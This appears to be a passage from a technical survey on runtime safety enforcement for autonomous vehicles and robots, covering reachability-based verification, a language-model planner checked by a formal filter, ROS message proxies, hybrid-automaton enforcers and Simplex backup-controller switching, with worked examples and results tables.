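A slow car in the right lane might stay there or move left. Within a few seconds its reachable set covers both lanes, so no trajectory that avoids the whole set can overtake it. But the slow car cannot be in both lanes at once, and a human driver passes on whichever side stays open. Da (2022), in *Comprehensive Reactive Safety*, argues from such cases that avoiding the whole set is sufficient for safety but far from necessary. A planner typically replaces its trajectory ten times a second, so the car executes only about the first hundredth of a ten-second plan,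 and the planner can revise the rest as the slow car moves.

Da proposes planning a *strategy*, which contains a separate trajectory for each possible future. Each trajectory has to avoid collisions only in its own future. Any two trajectories must be identical until their futures have diverged and the sensing delay has passed, because the car cannot tell before then which future is happening. Da proves that a car following such a strategy does not collide if the actual future is among those predicted. In simulation, the strategy handles merges and left turns where planners that need one trajectory to be safe in every predicted future fail.

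Pek and Althoff's method already has some of this freedom, since the car may keep to its plan until the time-to-react. But its escape is a single trajectory that must work whatever other road users lawfully do, so the method rejects some manoeuvres that a strategy would allow. The car can, however, follow that trajectory with its sensors off. A strategy fails if the car loses its sensors partway, as Da acknowledges, and the car then needs a fixed trajectory to fall back on. An enforcer exists partly to deal with failures in the driving system, so there is good reason to keep the more restrictive escape at least as a backup.

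### A language model behind a safety filter

Verification does not depend on how the planner works, so the planner can be a language model. *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) describes the traffic to a language model in words and prompts it for a ranked list of three actions. Each action combines a speed choice, such as "accelerate", with a lane choice, such as "move right". SANDRA translates each action into a temporal-logic formula and computes which states the car could reach while carrying it out and avoiding the predicted positions of other road users. If the car has no reachable state at some moment, SANDRA rejects the action and tries the next. If all three fail, or the model does not answer in time, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory.

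In one example, the car was approaching traffic lights at 7.7 m/s under the instruction "drive faster". GPT-4o, a model that is now old, first suggested accelerating into the right lane, then entering it at a steady speed. SANDRA rejected both because of the vehicle ahead and accepted the third suggestion, to slow down and stay in lane. When Lin and colleagues added three German traffic rules to the check, the third suggestion failed too. The car was so close to the vehicle ahead that it could not restore a safe distance without braking abruptly, which another of the rules forbids without good reason. SANDRA therefore used the fail-safe trajectory and stopped the car.

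SANDRA overestimates the set of states that the car can reach, because computing it exactly is generally infeasible. If this set is empty, the action is unsafe, but a non-empty set does not prove that the car can drive a safe trajectory. The safety guarantee comes from the fail-safe trajectory, which SANDRA computes in parallel.

Lin and colleagues compared SANDRA with DiLu, a driving agent that also uses a language model but has no formal check, on a simulated motorway. The three settings were four lanes, four lanes with denser traffic, and five lanes with the same dense traffic. Each table cell gives the results in that order, from 30 runs per setting.

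| System | Runs without a collision | Average distance in completed runs (m) | Time steps in fail-safe mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93%, 53%, 77% | 117, 95, 102 | none available |
| SANDRA, predicting the most likely movements | 83%, 73%, 83% | 114, 94, 99 | 7%, 7%, 7% |
| SANDRA, predicting all lawful movements | 100%, 100%, 100% | 114, 89, 86 | 4%, 7%, 8% |
| SANDRA, all lawful movements and traffic rules | 100%, 100%, 100% | 86, 70, 72 | 26%, 27%, 26% |

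The filter helped much less when it checked actions against only the most likely movements, and in the first setting it did worse than no filter. Checking against all lawful movements removed the collisions but slightly reduced the distance the car drove. Adding traffic rules to the check reduced that distance much more, partly because most runs started with the car already too close to the vehicle ahead. Even with the rules added, the car complied with all three on only about 20 of 30 time steps per run.

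These results are encouraging, but the simulations did not test the worst case, because the other vehicles followed a standard model of a sensible driver and did not try to exploit every lawful movement. The simulator also had no emergency manoeuvre, so Lin and colleagues used a stronger version of its "slower" command as the fail-safe.

The safety check took 0.033 seconds on average, while GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to answer and a small local model took 0.67 seconds. A car at 25 m/s travels 139 metres in 5.56 seconds, so on a real road its fail-safe trajectory would often take over before the answer arrived. Checking all twelve possible actions was faster than waiting for a language model to answer. The model's role is therefore to judge which safe action is best, and the collision guarantee doesn't depend on it.

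### What the collision guarantee rests on

Online verification guarantees that the car will not collide, provided that four assumptions hold:

- Other road users stay within the movements that the verifier treats as lawful and physically possible.
- The car detects every relevant road user and measures its position and speed within the error that the verifier allows for.
- The tyres and brakes deliver the forces that the fail-safe trajectory needs.
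- The verifier finishes its computations, and the brakes and steering respond, within the expected time.

If another driver breaks the law, the car may still crash, but its maker can then show that someone else was to blame. Pek and Althoff present this as an advantage. It is one in court, but it helps the passengers less, particularly if the verifier's own intervention exposes them to the other driver's mistake. The fail-safe planner ignores vehicles behind the car in its own lane, because the law requires them to keep their distance. If the car brakes hard in front of a tailgater, the guarantee covers only who is to blame for a collision. The verifier can sometimes adapt by widening the set of positions it predicts for a vehicle that it has already detected breaking the rules.

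The guarantee is weaker still when a verifier predicts a narrower range of behaviour. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) describes a verifier that protects a one-tenth-scale racing car by computing everywhere the car might go, but assumes that its opponents will keep their present speed and direction for a short time. An opponent that brakes legally would break this assumption.

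If the car fails to detect a road user, the verifier computes no set for it, so there is no guarantee that the car will avoid that road user. The argument that the car would not be to blame for a collision also fails, because a court could reasonably hold the car's maker responsible for what its sensors missed.

An error in the friction estimate affects every trajectory. The fallback to the last accepted trajectory protects the car when the verifier cannot find a new one, but if the verifier has overestimated the grip, the old trajectory relies on the same error. A separate friction check doesn't solve this by itself. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (Stahl, Eicher and colleagues, 2020) describes a supervisor for a racing car that tests whether the combined force for braking and steering exceeds the available grip. On a bend with a radius of 50 metres, a car travelling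 at 15 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² needs a total acceleration of 6.7 m/s². A friction coefficient of 0.6 allows only 5.9 m/s², so the supervisor would reject the plan. But this check depends on the coefficient, which Stahl and colleagues assume the perception system provides without error.

Slow computation is the easiest of the four failures to handle. If the verifier misses its deadline, the car continues on its last accepted trajectory, which is still valid, though it may stop unnecessarily. Verification takes longer when more road users are nearby, so Gruber and Althoff, in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a verifier that quickly produces a rough, cautious answer and refines it while time remains. A slow brake is more serious because the fail-safe trajectory is computed for a particular response time.

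When the verifier finds no collision-free trajectory, the collision may still be avoidable. The solver may have failed, as it did 14 times on the Munich drive, or the sets may include movements that nobody makes. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, warn against a system that wrongly gives up on avoiding a collision and prepares for impact, and against one that recognises an unavoidable collision too late to prepare. Since 2021, German law has required automated cars to have a system designed to both avoid and reduce damage. On a straight road, braking hard is still worthwhile after the last safe moment has passed. In the slippery-road example, it reduces the impact speed from 29.3 to 16.5 m/s, which removes about two thirds of the car's kinetic energy.

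## Blocking, delaying and inserting commands

To make a car brake in time, an enforcer outside the driving software has to act through the messages that the software's parts send each other. It can block, delay or change a message, or add one of its own. The effect depends on how the receiving program reacts when a message changes or never arrives.

### A proxy and a separate judge

ROSMonitoring, a tool that generates monitors and filters for ROS, can place an enforcer between two programs without changing their code. Ferrando, Cardoso and colleagues (2020) describe its first version in *ROSMonitoring*. An engineer lists the topics to check in a configuration file. A generator then writes the code of a proxy and edits the files that launch the other programs, so that either the publisher or the subscriber uses a new topic name. In their example, a program that published on "chatter" now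 publishes on "chatter_mon", so its listener no longer receives its messages directly. The proxy subscribes to "chatter_mon" and publishes on "chatter", which lets it control which messages reach the listener.

The proxy translates each message into JSON, a common text format, and sends it to a separate program called the *oracle*, which holds the rule, checks the message against it and returns a verdict. Engineers can therefore write the rule in any language for which an oracle exists. Ferrando and colleagues provide two oracles, one of which accepts STL.

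For each topic, the engineer chooses whether the proxy only logs messages for later analysis or also filters them. When it filters, it rebuilds each message from the oracle's reply, so an oracle could also return a corrected message, such as one with a lower speed.

Ferrando and colleagues tried filtering on a simulation of Curiosity, NASA's Mars rover. A person sends the rover commands with a direction, a speed and a distance. The oracle rejects turns at a speed above 10 and straight movements above 15, limits set after tests so that the rover doesn't roll over. The proxy discards every command the oracle rejects.

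Discarding commands works for this rover because each command moves it a limited distance, so it stops when it receives no new one. A car travelling at 14 m/s does not stop when a braking command is discarded. Filtering is therefore best suited to commands that start a new manoeuvre when continuing the current one is safe.

Rules that combine several topics are harder to enforce, because messages can reach the proxy in the wrong order. *ROSMonitoring 2.0* adds a buffer that holds messages until the proxy can put them in order. Wrong verdicts were frequent without the buffer, but holding messages can delay the system or even deadlock it. For example, the proxy might hold a position message until a message arrives from the traffic-light detector, while the detector waits for that position to work out which light applies.

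### Stopping a message and stopping a behaviour

ROS 2 uses *actions* for robot tasks that take several seconds. *Actions* (Biggs, Perron and Loretz, 2019) describes the design. One program, the client, sends a goal to another, the server, which accepts or rejects it. The server reports progress while it works and then returns a result. An action consists of three services and two topics. The services, which are exchanges of a request and a reply, submit a goal, cancel it and fetch its result. The topics carry feedback and status. Each goal has a unique identifier because a server may be working on several at once.

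Suppose a car's lane change is an action, and a feedback message shows halfway through that the car is breaking a rule. If the proxy withholds this message, the client no longer learns how the manoeuvre is going, but the server goes on steering. *ROSMonitoring in Action*, the 2026 extension for ROS 2 actions, therefore gives the proxy a different response for each step:

| Message that breaks the rule | What the proxy does | Effect on the behaviour |
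|---|---|---|
| Request to start a goal | Rejects it without contacting the server | It never starts |
| Server's acceptance of a goal | Asks the server to cancel the goal and tells the client that it was rejected | It may start, and stops if the server agrees to cancel |
| Feedback or status | Asks the server to cancel the goal and withholds the message | It stops if the server agrees to cancel |
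| Request for the result | Replies "status unknown" | It continues |
| Request to cancel a goal | Refuses | It continues |

To cancel a single goal, the proxy needs its identifier, so it keeps a list of accepted goals. Under ROS 2's *action_msgs/srv/CancelGoal Service*, a cancellation request with an identifier and no timestamp applies only to that goal, while a request with both fields empty cancels every goal on the server. When the proxy blocks a request to start a goal, it has to send a properly formed rejection, because otherwise the client would wait indefinitely for an answer.

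Even with the right identifier, the proxy can only request cancellation. Biggs and colleagues specify that a goal begins to cancel only if the server accepts the request, and that the server may first do some clean-up. Clean-up is essential for a lane change, since a car that stops steering between two lanes is worse off than one that finishes the change or returns to its lane. The server's developer has to write the clean-up code. According to *rclpy.action.server module*, the reference page for ROS's Python library, a server accepts every goal and refuses every cancellation by default.

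An enforcer working with such a default server could appear to have stopped an action that is still running. If the server accepts a goal and the oracle finds a violation, the proxy requests cancellation, waits for the reply and then tells the client that the goal was rejected. The procedure in *ROSMonitoring in Action* has no separate step for a server that refuses to cancel, so the client would receive the same message while the car changed lanes. The proxy can avoid this by rejecting the goal before the server receives it, but only if it can recognise the violation from the request.

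The paper's case study tests only this early rejection, and on a robot rather than a car. The robot, which exists in simulation, is a wheeled Husky base with a Kinova arm and gripper. One program plans its driving and another plans the arm's movements, and neither knows what the other is doing. The proxy enforces three rules across both:

- The robot may start driving only if its arm is folded or in a compact carrying position.
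- It may not start a new arm movement while driving.
- It may not open the gripper while driving.

In one scenario, the robot sets off on a five-metre drive and then receives a request to unfold its arm. Without the proxy, the arm moves during the drive. The proxy keeps the request from reaching the arm controller, and the robot continues to its destination. In the other scenario, the robot is carrying a box and, after two metres, receives a request to open the gripper. It drops the box without the proxy but keeps hold of it when the proxy is running. A similar proxy in a robotaxi could refuse to open the doors while the car is moving.

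These rules are among the easier ones to enforce because, like "no lane change for 3 seconds after an alarm", each can be broken only by a new request, which the proxy can refuse. But their wording leaves a gap. Suppose the arm starts to unfold and a request to drive arrives a tenth of a second later. The first rule allows the drive because the arm is still close enough to its folded position to count as folded. The other two rules restrict only new requests, so the arm keeps unfolding while the robot drives. *ROSMonitoring in Action* mentions a related case, in which a robot finishes grasping a fixed handle and then drives off while still holding it. The paper proposes adding a model of the robot's physical condition and leaves tests of cancellation to future work.

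### Editing a cruise controller's commands

An enforcer for a moving car also has to insert commands that the controller never issued. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, the source of the earlier cruise-control example, describes an enforcer that does this to keep a car more than 10 metres behind another that drives at a constant 50 km/h.

The enforcer uses a hybrid automaton with five driving modes and a sixth state for violations, which it cannot leave. A mode's *invariant* is the condition that must hold while the car is in that mode, and a *guard* is a condition that must hold for a command to take effect. In the example, a guard lets the car begin to accelerate only if the gap is above 100 metres. The invariants require the car to leave the accelerating mode when the gap falls below 100 metres and the cruising mode when it falls below 70 metres.

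The controller issues one command per second, which may be "stutter", meaning that the previous command continues. For each command, the enforcer calculates how the gap will develop until the next one and chooses among four responses:

- **Pass.** If the guard holds, the command goes through unchanged.
- **Suppress.** If the guard does not hold, the enforcer sends "stutter" instead and remembers the command.
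- **Delay.** When the car reaches the limit of its current mode, the enforcer checks whether the guard of the remembered command now holds. If so, it releases the command.
- **Insert.** If there is no remembered command, or its guard still does not hold, the enforcer issues another command whose guard does.

The example starts with the car 95 metres behind, at 10 m/s. Its controller is faulty and accelerates too much:

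| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Controller's command | Enforcer's output | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 98.9 | accelerate | stutter | The gap is below 100 m. |
| 1.29 | 100.0 | none | accelerate | The gap has reached 100 m, so the enforcer releases the delayed command. |
| 2.0 and 3.0 | above 100 | accelerate | accelerate | The guard holds. |
| 5.22 | 100.0 | none | cruise | The gap has fallen back to 100 m. |
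| 6.0 | 95.6 | cruise | cruise | The car is already cruising. |
| 9.0 | 79.2 | accelerate | stutter | The gap is below 100 m. |
| 10.67 | 70.0 | none | decelerate | The gap has fallen to 70 m. |

At 10.67 seconds the enforcer still has the "accelerate" command from 9.0 seconds stored. The command's guard does not hold, so the enforcer discards it and inserts "decelerate". When the trace ends at 15 seconds, the gap is 55.6 metres and the car is slowing towards the speed of the one in front. If it keeps decelerating at the same rate, the gap stops shrinking at about 55 metres. Without the enforcer, the gap falls below 10 metres before 15 seconds.

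Delaying "accelerate" by 0.29 seconds is harmless because accelerating later is more cautious, but the same delay to a braking command would make the car less safe. The algorithm treats both commands alike, so the engineer must choose guards that never delay braking. As printed, the algorithm also keeps a suppressed command in memory after the controller has issued a different one. This causes no problem in the example, but with other guards the enforcer could execute a command that the controller had already replaced.

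The ability to act between commands is the main advance over the enforcers of Pinisetty and colleagues, which edit the program's messages once per step. At 10 seconds the gap is 73.8 metres, and a second later it would be about 68. An enforcer that could act only at whole seconds would have to slow the car at 10 seconds, earlier than the automaton requires, or at 11 seconds, when the gap would already be below the limit.

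### What the proof covers

According to the paper, the enforcer is sound and transparent for any automaton that meets the enforceability condition. Soundness here also covers the time between commands, and transparency also requires that the enforcer insert no commands while the trace complies. Like the enforcers of Pinisetty and colleagues, this enforcer must respond immediately and cannot take back what it has sent.

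The proof sketch assumes that the trace complies so far and considers three cases for what happens next. If a command keeps the trace compliant, the enforcer lets it pass. If a command would break the rule, the enforcer replaces it with "stutter". If the car is about to reach a limit between commands, the enforcer inserts a correction. This argument mainly supports soundness, and it assumes that "stutter" is safe in the second case and that a useful correction exists in the third. The enforceability condition is supposed to guarantee that correction, but the "stutter" loophole makes the condition too weak to do so. Engineers would need to check separately that their automaton has no dead ends.

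Transparency is measured against the automaton, which is much stricter than the original 10-metre rule. If the final "accelerate" adds 1 m/s², as the first one does, an enforcer could have passed every controller command and begun braking only at 12.5 seconds. The gap would then have been about 34 metres, and braking at 3 m/s² would have kept it above 10. The paper's enforcer intervened from the first second. Its wide margins are sensible in traffic, because braking that late works only if the car in front keeps its speed. An engineer who reads that an enforcer is transparent should ask which specification it was measured against.

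The proof does not cover a lead car that brakes, because the automaton's equations fix that car's speed at 50 km/h. The paper also derives the automaton's limits from a curve of safe speeds that assumes braking at 6 m/s², while the car in the example can brake at only 3 m/s². This does not affect the result, because the car in the trace stays far from the curve, but a car driving on the curve could not slow down in time.

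In Bischopink's approach, cars on a motorway announce their intended actions, and a central unit, such as one at the roadside, looks for a combination that satisfies every car's specification before any of them acts. The lead car's braking would then be checked as part of the plan instead of assumed. The approach requires every nearby car to communicate and to do what it has announced, and so far it exists only in theory.

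The method also works only with the simpler classes of hybrid automata, for which a program can always compute when the car will reach a limit. These include timed automata, whose variables are all clocks, and certain automata in which each variable changes at a rate within fixed bounds. The cruise-control example does not fit these classes well, because the gap changes at a rate that depends on the car's changing speed. The calculation is still easy in that example, since the enforcer follows a single path from the measured speed and gap, and that path is quadratic under constant acceleration. It would be much harder with steering, changing grip and several other vehicles. The only evidence that the enforcer works in practice is one 15-second simulated trace.

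### Overriding a learned driver

Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues report a larger set of experiments in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*. They added an enforcer to AI agents that drive on a simulated motorway. In each cycle, an agent chooses one of five actions: faster, slower, no change, one lane left or one lane right. The enforcer reads this choice and the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, then either lets the choice through or replaces it.

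The enforcement rules are short:

- **Super safe.** Slow down if the gap to the vehicle ahead is below a fixed worst-case distance, calculated for a car at top speed behind a stationary vehicle.
- **Safe.** Slow down if the gap is below the RSS distance for the current speeds.
- **Fast.** Speed up if the gap exceeds the RSS distance by a set margin, such as 70%.
- **Keep right.** Move one lane to the right if that lane is free.

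Bombarda and colleagues wrote the rules in Asmeta, a set of tools for building and analysing formal models. They analysed the model before the experiments and then ran that same model as the enforcer, which removes the risk of mistakes in translating a model into code. For the version that combines the "safe" and "fast" rules, a model checker proved that the output is "slower" when the gap is below the RSS distance, "faster" when it is above the larger threshold, and the agent's own action in between. These proofs cover the enforcer's output but not whether the car avoids collisions. Bombarda and colleagues state that the enforcer cannot guarantee a safe state in every situation, for example if it receives fresh observations too rarely.

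The experiments covered 24 configurations, each run 50 times for up to 100 simulated seconds. There were 210 crashes in 400 runs without the enforcer and one in 800 runs with it. Most of this difference comes from an agent whose training rewarded collisions, which crashed in all 200 of its runs without the enforcer. The ordinary agent, trained to avoid collisions, crashed 10 times in 200 runs without the enforcer, always on the three-lane road, and never crashed with it. These results show that the enforcer can contain a very bad driver, but the ordinary agent's results are a better indication of what it would add to a reasonably good one.

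On a single lane, where the ordinary agent never crashed even without help, the results show how differently the rules affect driving. The agent made one decision per second in these runs:

| Enforcement rules | Actions replaced | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.97 km |
| Super safe | 15% | 0.08 km |
| Safe | 21% | 0.89 km |
| Safe and fast | 40% | 1.44 km |

The "super safe" enforcer replaced the fewest actions but interfered the most, since the car covered only 80 metres in 100 seconds. It slowed the car until the vehicle ahead was out of sight. The enforcer acts only when it observes a vehicle ahead, so it did nothing as the agent then slowed to a stop by itself. The number of interventions is therefore a poor measure of intrusiveness unless the effect of each one on the drive is also considered. The combined rules replaced twice as many actions as the "safe" rule alone,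 but many of the extra replacements told a hesitant agent to speed up. These made the drive faster and were not needed for safety.

The agent that sought collisions drove 1.47 kilometres under the "safe" rule, further than the ordinary agent drove without an enforcer. It always tried to go faster, and the enforcer replaced about half of its actions.

The one crash with the enforcer happened on the three-lane road, with the collision-seeking agent making one decision per second. The enforcer receives data on only the four closest vehicles ahead, in any lane. Vehicles in other lanes filled all four places, so the data omitted the nearest vehicle in the car's own lane until the car overtook one of the others. The enforcer treated the lane as empty until then, and with a second between decisions, it was too late to avoid the crash. At two decisions per second, no crashes occurred in the original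 50 runs or in 50 more. More frequent decisions let the car brake sooner after a vehicle appears in the data, but the enforcer still treats missing data as an empty road.

The rule for keeping right has a similar weakness. The enforcer considers the right lane free if no vehicle would be ahead of the car after the move, and it does not check for vehicles coming up from behind. When the gap ahead is too short and it considers the right lane free, the enforcer changes lanes instead of braking, and it does not intervene again until the lane change is complete. On a real motorway, it could move the car into the path of a faster vehicle, which is the reckless cutting-in that RSS forbids. RSS includes a formula for the safe distance between vehicles side by side, but Bombarda and colleagues did not use it because the case study's specification left out some of the values it needs, such as the maximum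 sideways acceleration.

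## Switching to a backup controller

Bombarda and colleagues' enforcer corrects individual actions of a driving agent, which otherwise stays in control. An enforcer can also hand control to a second, simpler controller for a longer period. In this design, called the *Simplex architecture*, the backup takes over the throttle, brakes and steering before the main controller can bring the car into a situation the backup could not handle. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used the architecture to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to upgrade control software during operation. More recent projects use it to guard against unsafe outputs from neural networks.

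### Three parts and what needs a proof

A Simplex system has three parts:

- The **main controller** performs well but has no proof of safety.
- The **backup controller** is simple enough for engineers to prove safe, and usually performs worse.
- The **switch** regularly reads the state of the system and selects which controller's commands take effect.

Only the backup controller and the switch need to be proven safe. The main controller can be a neural network that nobody fully understands, as long as the engineers know the limits on its commands, such as its maximum acceleration.

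The proof for the backup holds only if it takes over in time. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give the example of a rover whose backup brakes as hard as it can. The backup prevents a collision if the rover's braking distance, v²/2a, is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle when it takes over. In general, the recoverable states for a given backup are the largest set R that meets two conditions:

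```
1. No state in R is unsafe.
2. If the system is in R and the backup chooses the action,
   the next state is also in R.
```

This definition is narrower than the earlier one, which only required that some safe action exist. Here the backup itself must choose the safe action, so a limited backup has fewer recoverable states. In Pek and Althoff's example of a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 13.9 m/s, a backup that can swerve into a free lane can take over as late as 17 metres away. A backup that only brakes is easier to prove correct, but it has to take over by 28 metres.

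### The switching rule

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) presents a programming framework for robots with an exact rule for switching to the backup controller and back. The switch runs every Δ seconds. The engineer defines a *safe set*, within which the backup can keep the robot indefinitely, and a smaller *inner set*.

```
If the main controller is in charge, and some sequence of commands
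could take the robot out of the safe set within 2Δ:
    switch to the backup.
If the backup is in charge, and the robot is in the inner set:
    switch to the main controller.
Otherwise:
    change nothing.
```

The look-ahead is two periods long because up to Δ seconds can pass before the next check, and up to another Δ before the backup issues its first command.

The rule is safe under three conditions. Both controllers must run at least once every Δ seconds. Starting from any point in the safe set, the backup must keep the robot there. And it must be impossible for any sequence of commands to take the robot from the inner set out of the safe set within 2Δ seconds.

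Desai and colleagues prove this by following the robot from one check to the next. If a check leaves the main controller in charge, no command can take the robot out of the safe set within 2Δ. The next check happens at least Δ before that time runs out, so if it switches to the backup, the backup issues its first command while the robot is still in the safe set. From then on, the backup keeps the robot there.

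The safe set must contain only recoverable states, and computing them is the hard part of the design. *SOTER* relies on existing reachability analysis tools to do this.

### A switch that acts one period late

Suppose a car approaches a broken-down lorry at 14 m/s. The backup brakes at 6 m/s², and the main controller may accelerate at up to 2 m/s². The more rarely the switch runs, the earlier the backup has to take over:

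| Time between checks | Smallest gap at which the main controller may stay in charge |
|---|---|
| None (continuous checking) | 16.3 m |
| 0.15 s, as in one of SOTER's drone modules | 22.1 m |
| 0.5 s | 36.3 m |

Suppose the checks are half a second apart and a programmer mistakenly makes the switch look ahead by one period instead of two. The limit falls from 36.3 to 26 metres. At a gap of 26.1 metres, the switch leaves the main controller in charge, and the car accelerates. At the next check the gap is 18.9 metres, the speed is 15 m/s, and the switch hands control to the backup. If the backup's first command comes half a second later, the car is by then 11.1 metres from the lorry at 16 m/s and needs 21.3 metres to stop. It hits the lorry at about 11 m/s (40 km/h).

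The backup in this example works as its designers proved, but the proof covers only takeovers inside the safe set. This one happened outside it, so the car has no guarantee. Könighofer and colleagues describe a method by Fulton and Platzer that can guide a learning system back towards the states that its proof covers. This makes unsafe behaviour less likely but does not restore the guarantee.

Slow software can have the same effect as a wrong look-ahead. SOTER's model treats each computation as instantaneous, so engineers have to add the real computing time and the brakes' response time to the two periods. They also have to plan for programs that run longer than expected. *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, by de Niza, Andersson and Moreno at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a *temporal enforcer* for this case. The operating system gives each task a time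 budget, and just before the budget runs out, a small piece of verified code issues a default safe command.

The idea was tested on a small drone that had to stay inside a virtual fence while a person steered it with a game controller. The slow component was the safety check itself, which used a theorem prover and had no guaranteed maximum running time. When the check took too long, the temporal enforcer made the drone hover, and the drone stayed inside the fence.

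A car in traffic has no default command as convenient as hovering. Stopping takes several seconds and may leave the car in a bad place, so the default has to be a manoeuvre prepared earlier, such as a fail-safe trajectory. De Niza and colleagues also point out that the main controller's command may still arrive late, based on old sensor data, and engineers have to decide whether the system should use it.

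### Handing control back

In the traditional design, according to Phan and colleagues, the backup keeps control permanently after it takes over. One bad command at the first junction could therefore slow a robotaxi for the rest of its trip. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a switch that also returns control to the main controller once the system is safe and stable.

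The main controller should not regain control as soon as the takeover condition stops holding, or the two controllers may alternate rapidly near the boundary. SOTER uses a stricter condition and returns control only when the system is within an inner set of safe states. A larger inner set gives the main controller more time in charge but makes frequent switching more likely, and SOTER lets the programmer choose the set's size.

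Phan and colleagues propose two other rules for returning control to the main controller. The first simulates the main controller for a number of time steps and returns control if the simulation triggers no new takeover. The second returns control when the system is far enough from the nearest state that would trigger a takeover. The printed formula for the second rule uses the farthest such state, which would allow a return almost anywhere, so it is better to implement the rule from the text.

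The switch can also take longer to decide whether to return control than whether to take over, because the car is safe while the backup drives. In traffic, the simulation depends on a forecast of what other drivers will do. If the forecast is wrong, the usual result is another takeover, because the takeover rule still applies.

SOTER guarantees a return to the main controller only if the backup eventually brings the robot into the inner set. A backup that only brakes may not do this. In the example above, a car that has stopped one metre behind the lorry cannot return to its main controller while the lorry stays there, because the main controller could drive into the lorry within the one-second look-ahead. The car is safe but stuck, and needs either a backup that can drive around the lorry or help from a person.

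Returning control to the main controller makes more sense if it will not repeat its mistake. In Phan and colleagues' system, the neural network keeps proposing actions while the backup drives, and a training program penalises the dangerous ones. The researchers compared two ways of training on a simulated task, balancing a pendulum upright. In one, the network learned from the safe action that the backup substituted for each dangerous one. In the other, the network received a penalty for its own dangerous action. In tests from 1,000 starting positions, the networks trained on substitutes proposed a dangerous action in every run, while the penalised networks never did.

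A driving agent trained behind an enforcer may come to depend on it if the agent never experiences the consequences of its mistakes. A pendulum is much simpler than traffic, however. A car that changed its own network between junctions would also be hard to allow under rules like China's, which require approval for software upgrades.

### Several switches in one vehicle

A single backup controller rarely suits every rule. SOTER's drone has three switches, which protect its route planning, its flight between waypoints and its battery. When the battery is low, the drone abandons its mission and lands, which would be an unsuitable response to a gust of wind.

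Desai and colleagues prove that the guarantees of several such modules hold together if no two modules control the same output. This condition is hard to meet in a car, where a switch for red lights and a switch for following distance both control the brakes. The theorem does not cover them as separate modules, so engineers would have to build a single switch whose safe set respects both rules, and a backup controller that can satisfy both at once.

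### Simplex-Drive

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles*, apply the architecture to a car that changes lanes in dense traffic. Their system, Simplex-Drive, has these parts:

- The main controller is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which means that it learned by trial and error from rewards.
- The backup uses *velocity obstacles*. In the basic form of this method, a controller works out which speeds and directions would lead to a collision with each nearby vehicle if that vehicle kept its present velocity, and then chooses one that would not.
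- A verified switch monitors the car and chooses between the two controllers according to safety conditions.

Chen and colleagues prove the design correct. In their simulations, it kept the car safe without reducing performance, even when the network's choices would have taken the car out of the safe states. *Runtime Assurance of Learning-Based Lane Changing Control for Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2022) also studies how to safeguard a learned lane-changing controller.

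The simulations support the proof, but they cannot show how well its assumptions hold on a real road. As with RSS, the backup's guarantee covers only as much braking and swerving by other drivers as its designers allowed for.

### Safe driving that fails the mission

A Simplex system protects only the property that defines its safe set. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested faults that threaten other properties. On their simulated motorway, a car had to pass required checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and reach its goal on a limited fuel budget. The faults they inserted into the high-level commands could make the car skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted region or waste too much fuel to finish, without necessarily causing a collision.

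The study compared six set-ups in 108 simulated runs each, with the same traffic and faults. "Platform safety" covers the distance to other vehicles, the time to a collision and the margin to the edge of the road.

| Set-up | Successful missions | Mission faults detected | Restricted-region violations | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 44% | 0% | 31% | 0 |
| ORCA, a collision-avoidance method | 40% | 0% | 41% | 49.6 |
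| Simplex, adapted from Simplex-Drive | 44% | 0% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Prediction of platform safety only | 48% | 0% | 31% | 2.8 |
| Check of the current mission state | 44% | 41% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Prediction of platform safety and mission | 73% | 59% | 15% | 5.4 |

The margin of error is about nine percentage points, so the differences among the first five success rates mean little. The last rate is clearly higher.

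The three platform-safety enforcers detected no mission faults because they did not check for any. The experiment shows that adding such an enforcer does not protect against this class of fault. This is not evidence that Simplex is a poor design, since Tsai and Hariri chose faults that a platform-safety enforcer is not designed to stop.

The check of the current mission state enforced the right property but acted too late. It detected 41% of the faults and triggered the fallback about 30 times per run, yet no more missions succeeded than without it. Once the car has driven past its checkpoint or used too much fuel, slowing down does not undo the mistake. With a fuel budget, "reach the goal" becomes a safety property whose recoverable states are those in which the car has enough fuel left to reach the remaining checkpoints and the goal. An enforcer has to act before the car leaves these states.

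The successful monitor predicts how each command would play out over several steps, and replaces the command if the prediction breaks either kind of rule. The length of the prediction mattered a great deal:

| Steps predicted | Successful missions | Future faults detected | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 97% | 16.8 |
| 2 | 54% | 94% | 15.4 |
| 4 | 72% | 86% | 5.2 |
| 8 | 73% | 75% | 5.5 |

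The shortest prediction had the highest detection rate and the lowest success rate. A monitor's detection rate is therefore a poor measure of its usefulness in an enforcer, unless its warnings leave enough time to act.

Tsai and Hariri also replaced the rule-based planner with a neural network that its developers had trained only for motorway driving. In 36 runs per set-up, the network succeeded in 28% of missions on its own, 25% with a platform-safety enforcer and 75% with the mission monitor. It had no training on checkpoints, so its poor result on its own is unsurprising. The improvement with the mission monitor suggests that the monitor does not depend on one particular planner.

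### When the backup is the danger

The mission monitor still failed in 30 runs, and in all 30 the fallback had already taken over. Of these failures, 24 involved platform safety. The fallback followed the lane and slowed down, which was often not enough in dense traffic. The algorithm checks the planner's command but not the fallback command that replaces it. It therefore lacks what Simplex's guarantee depends on, a backup that engineers have proved safe from the state in which it takes over.

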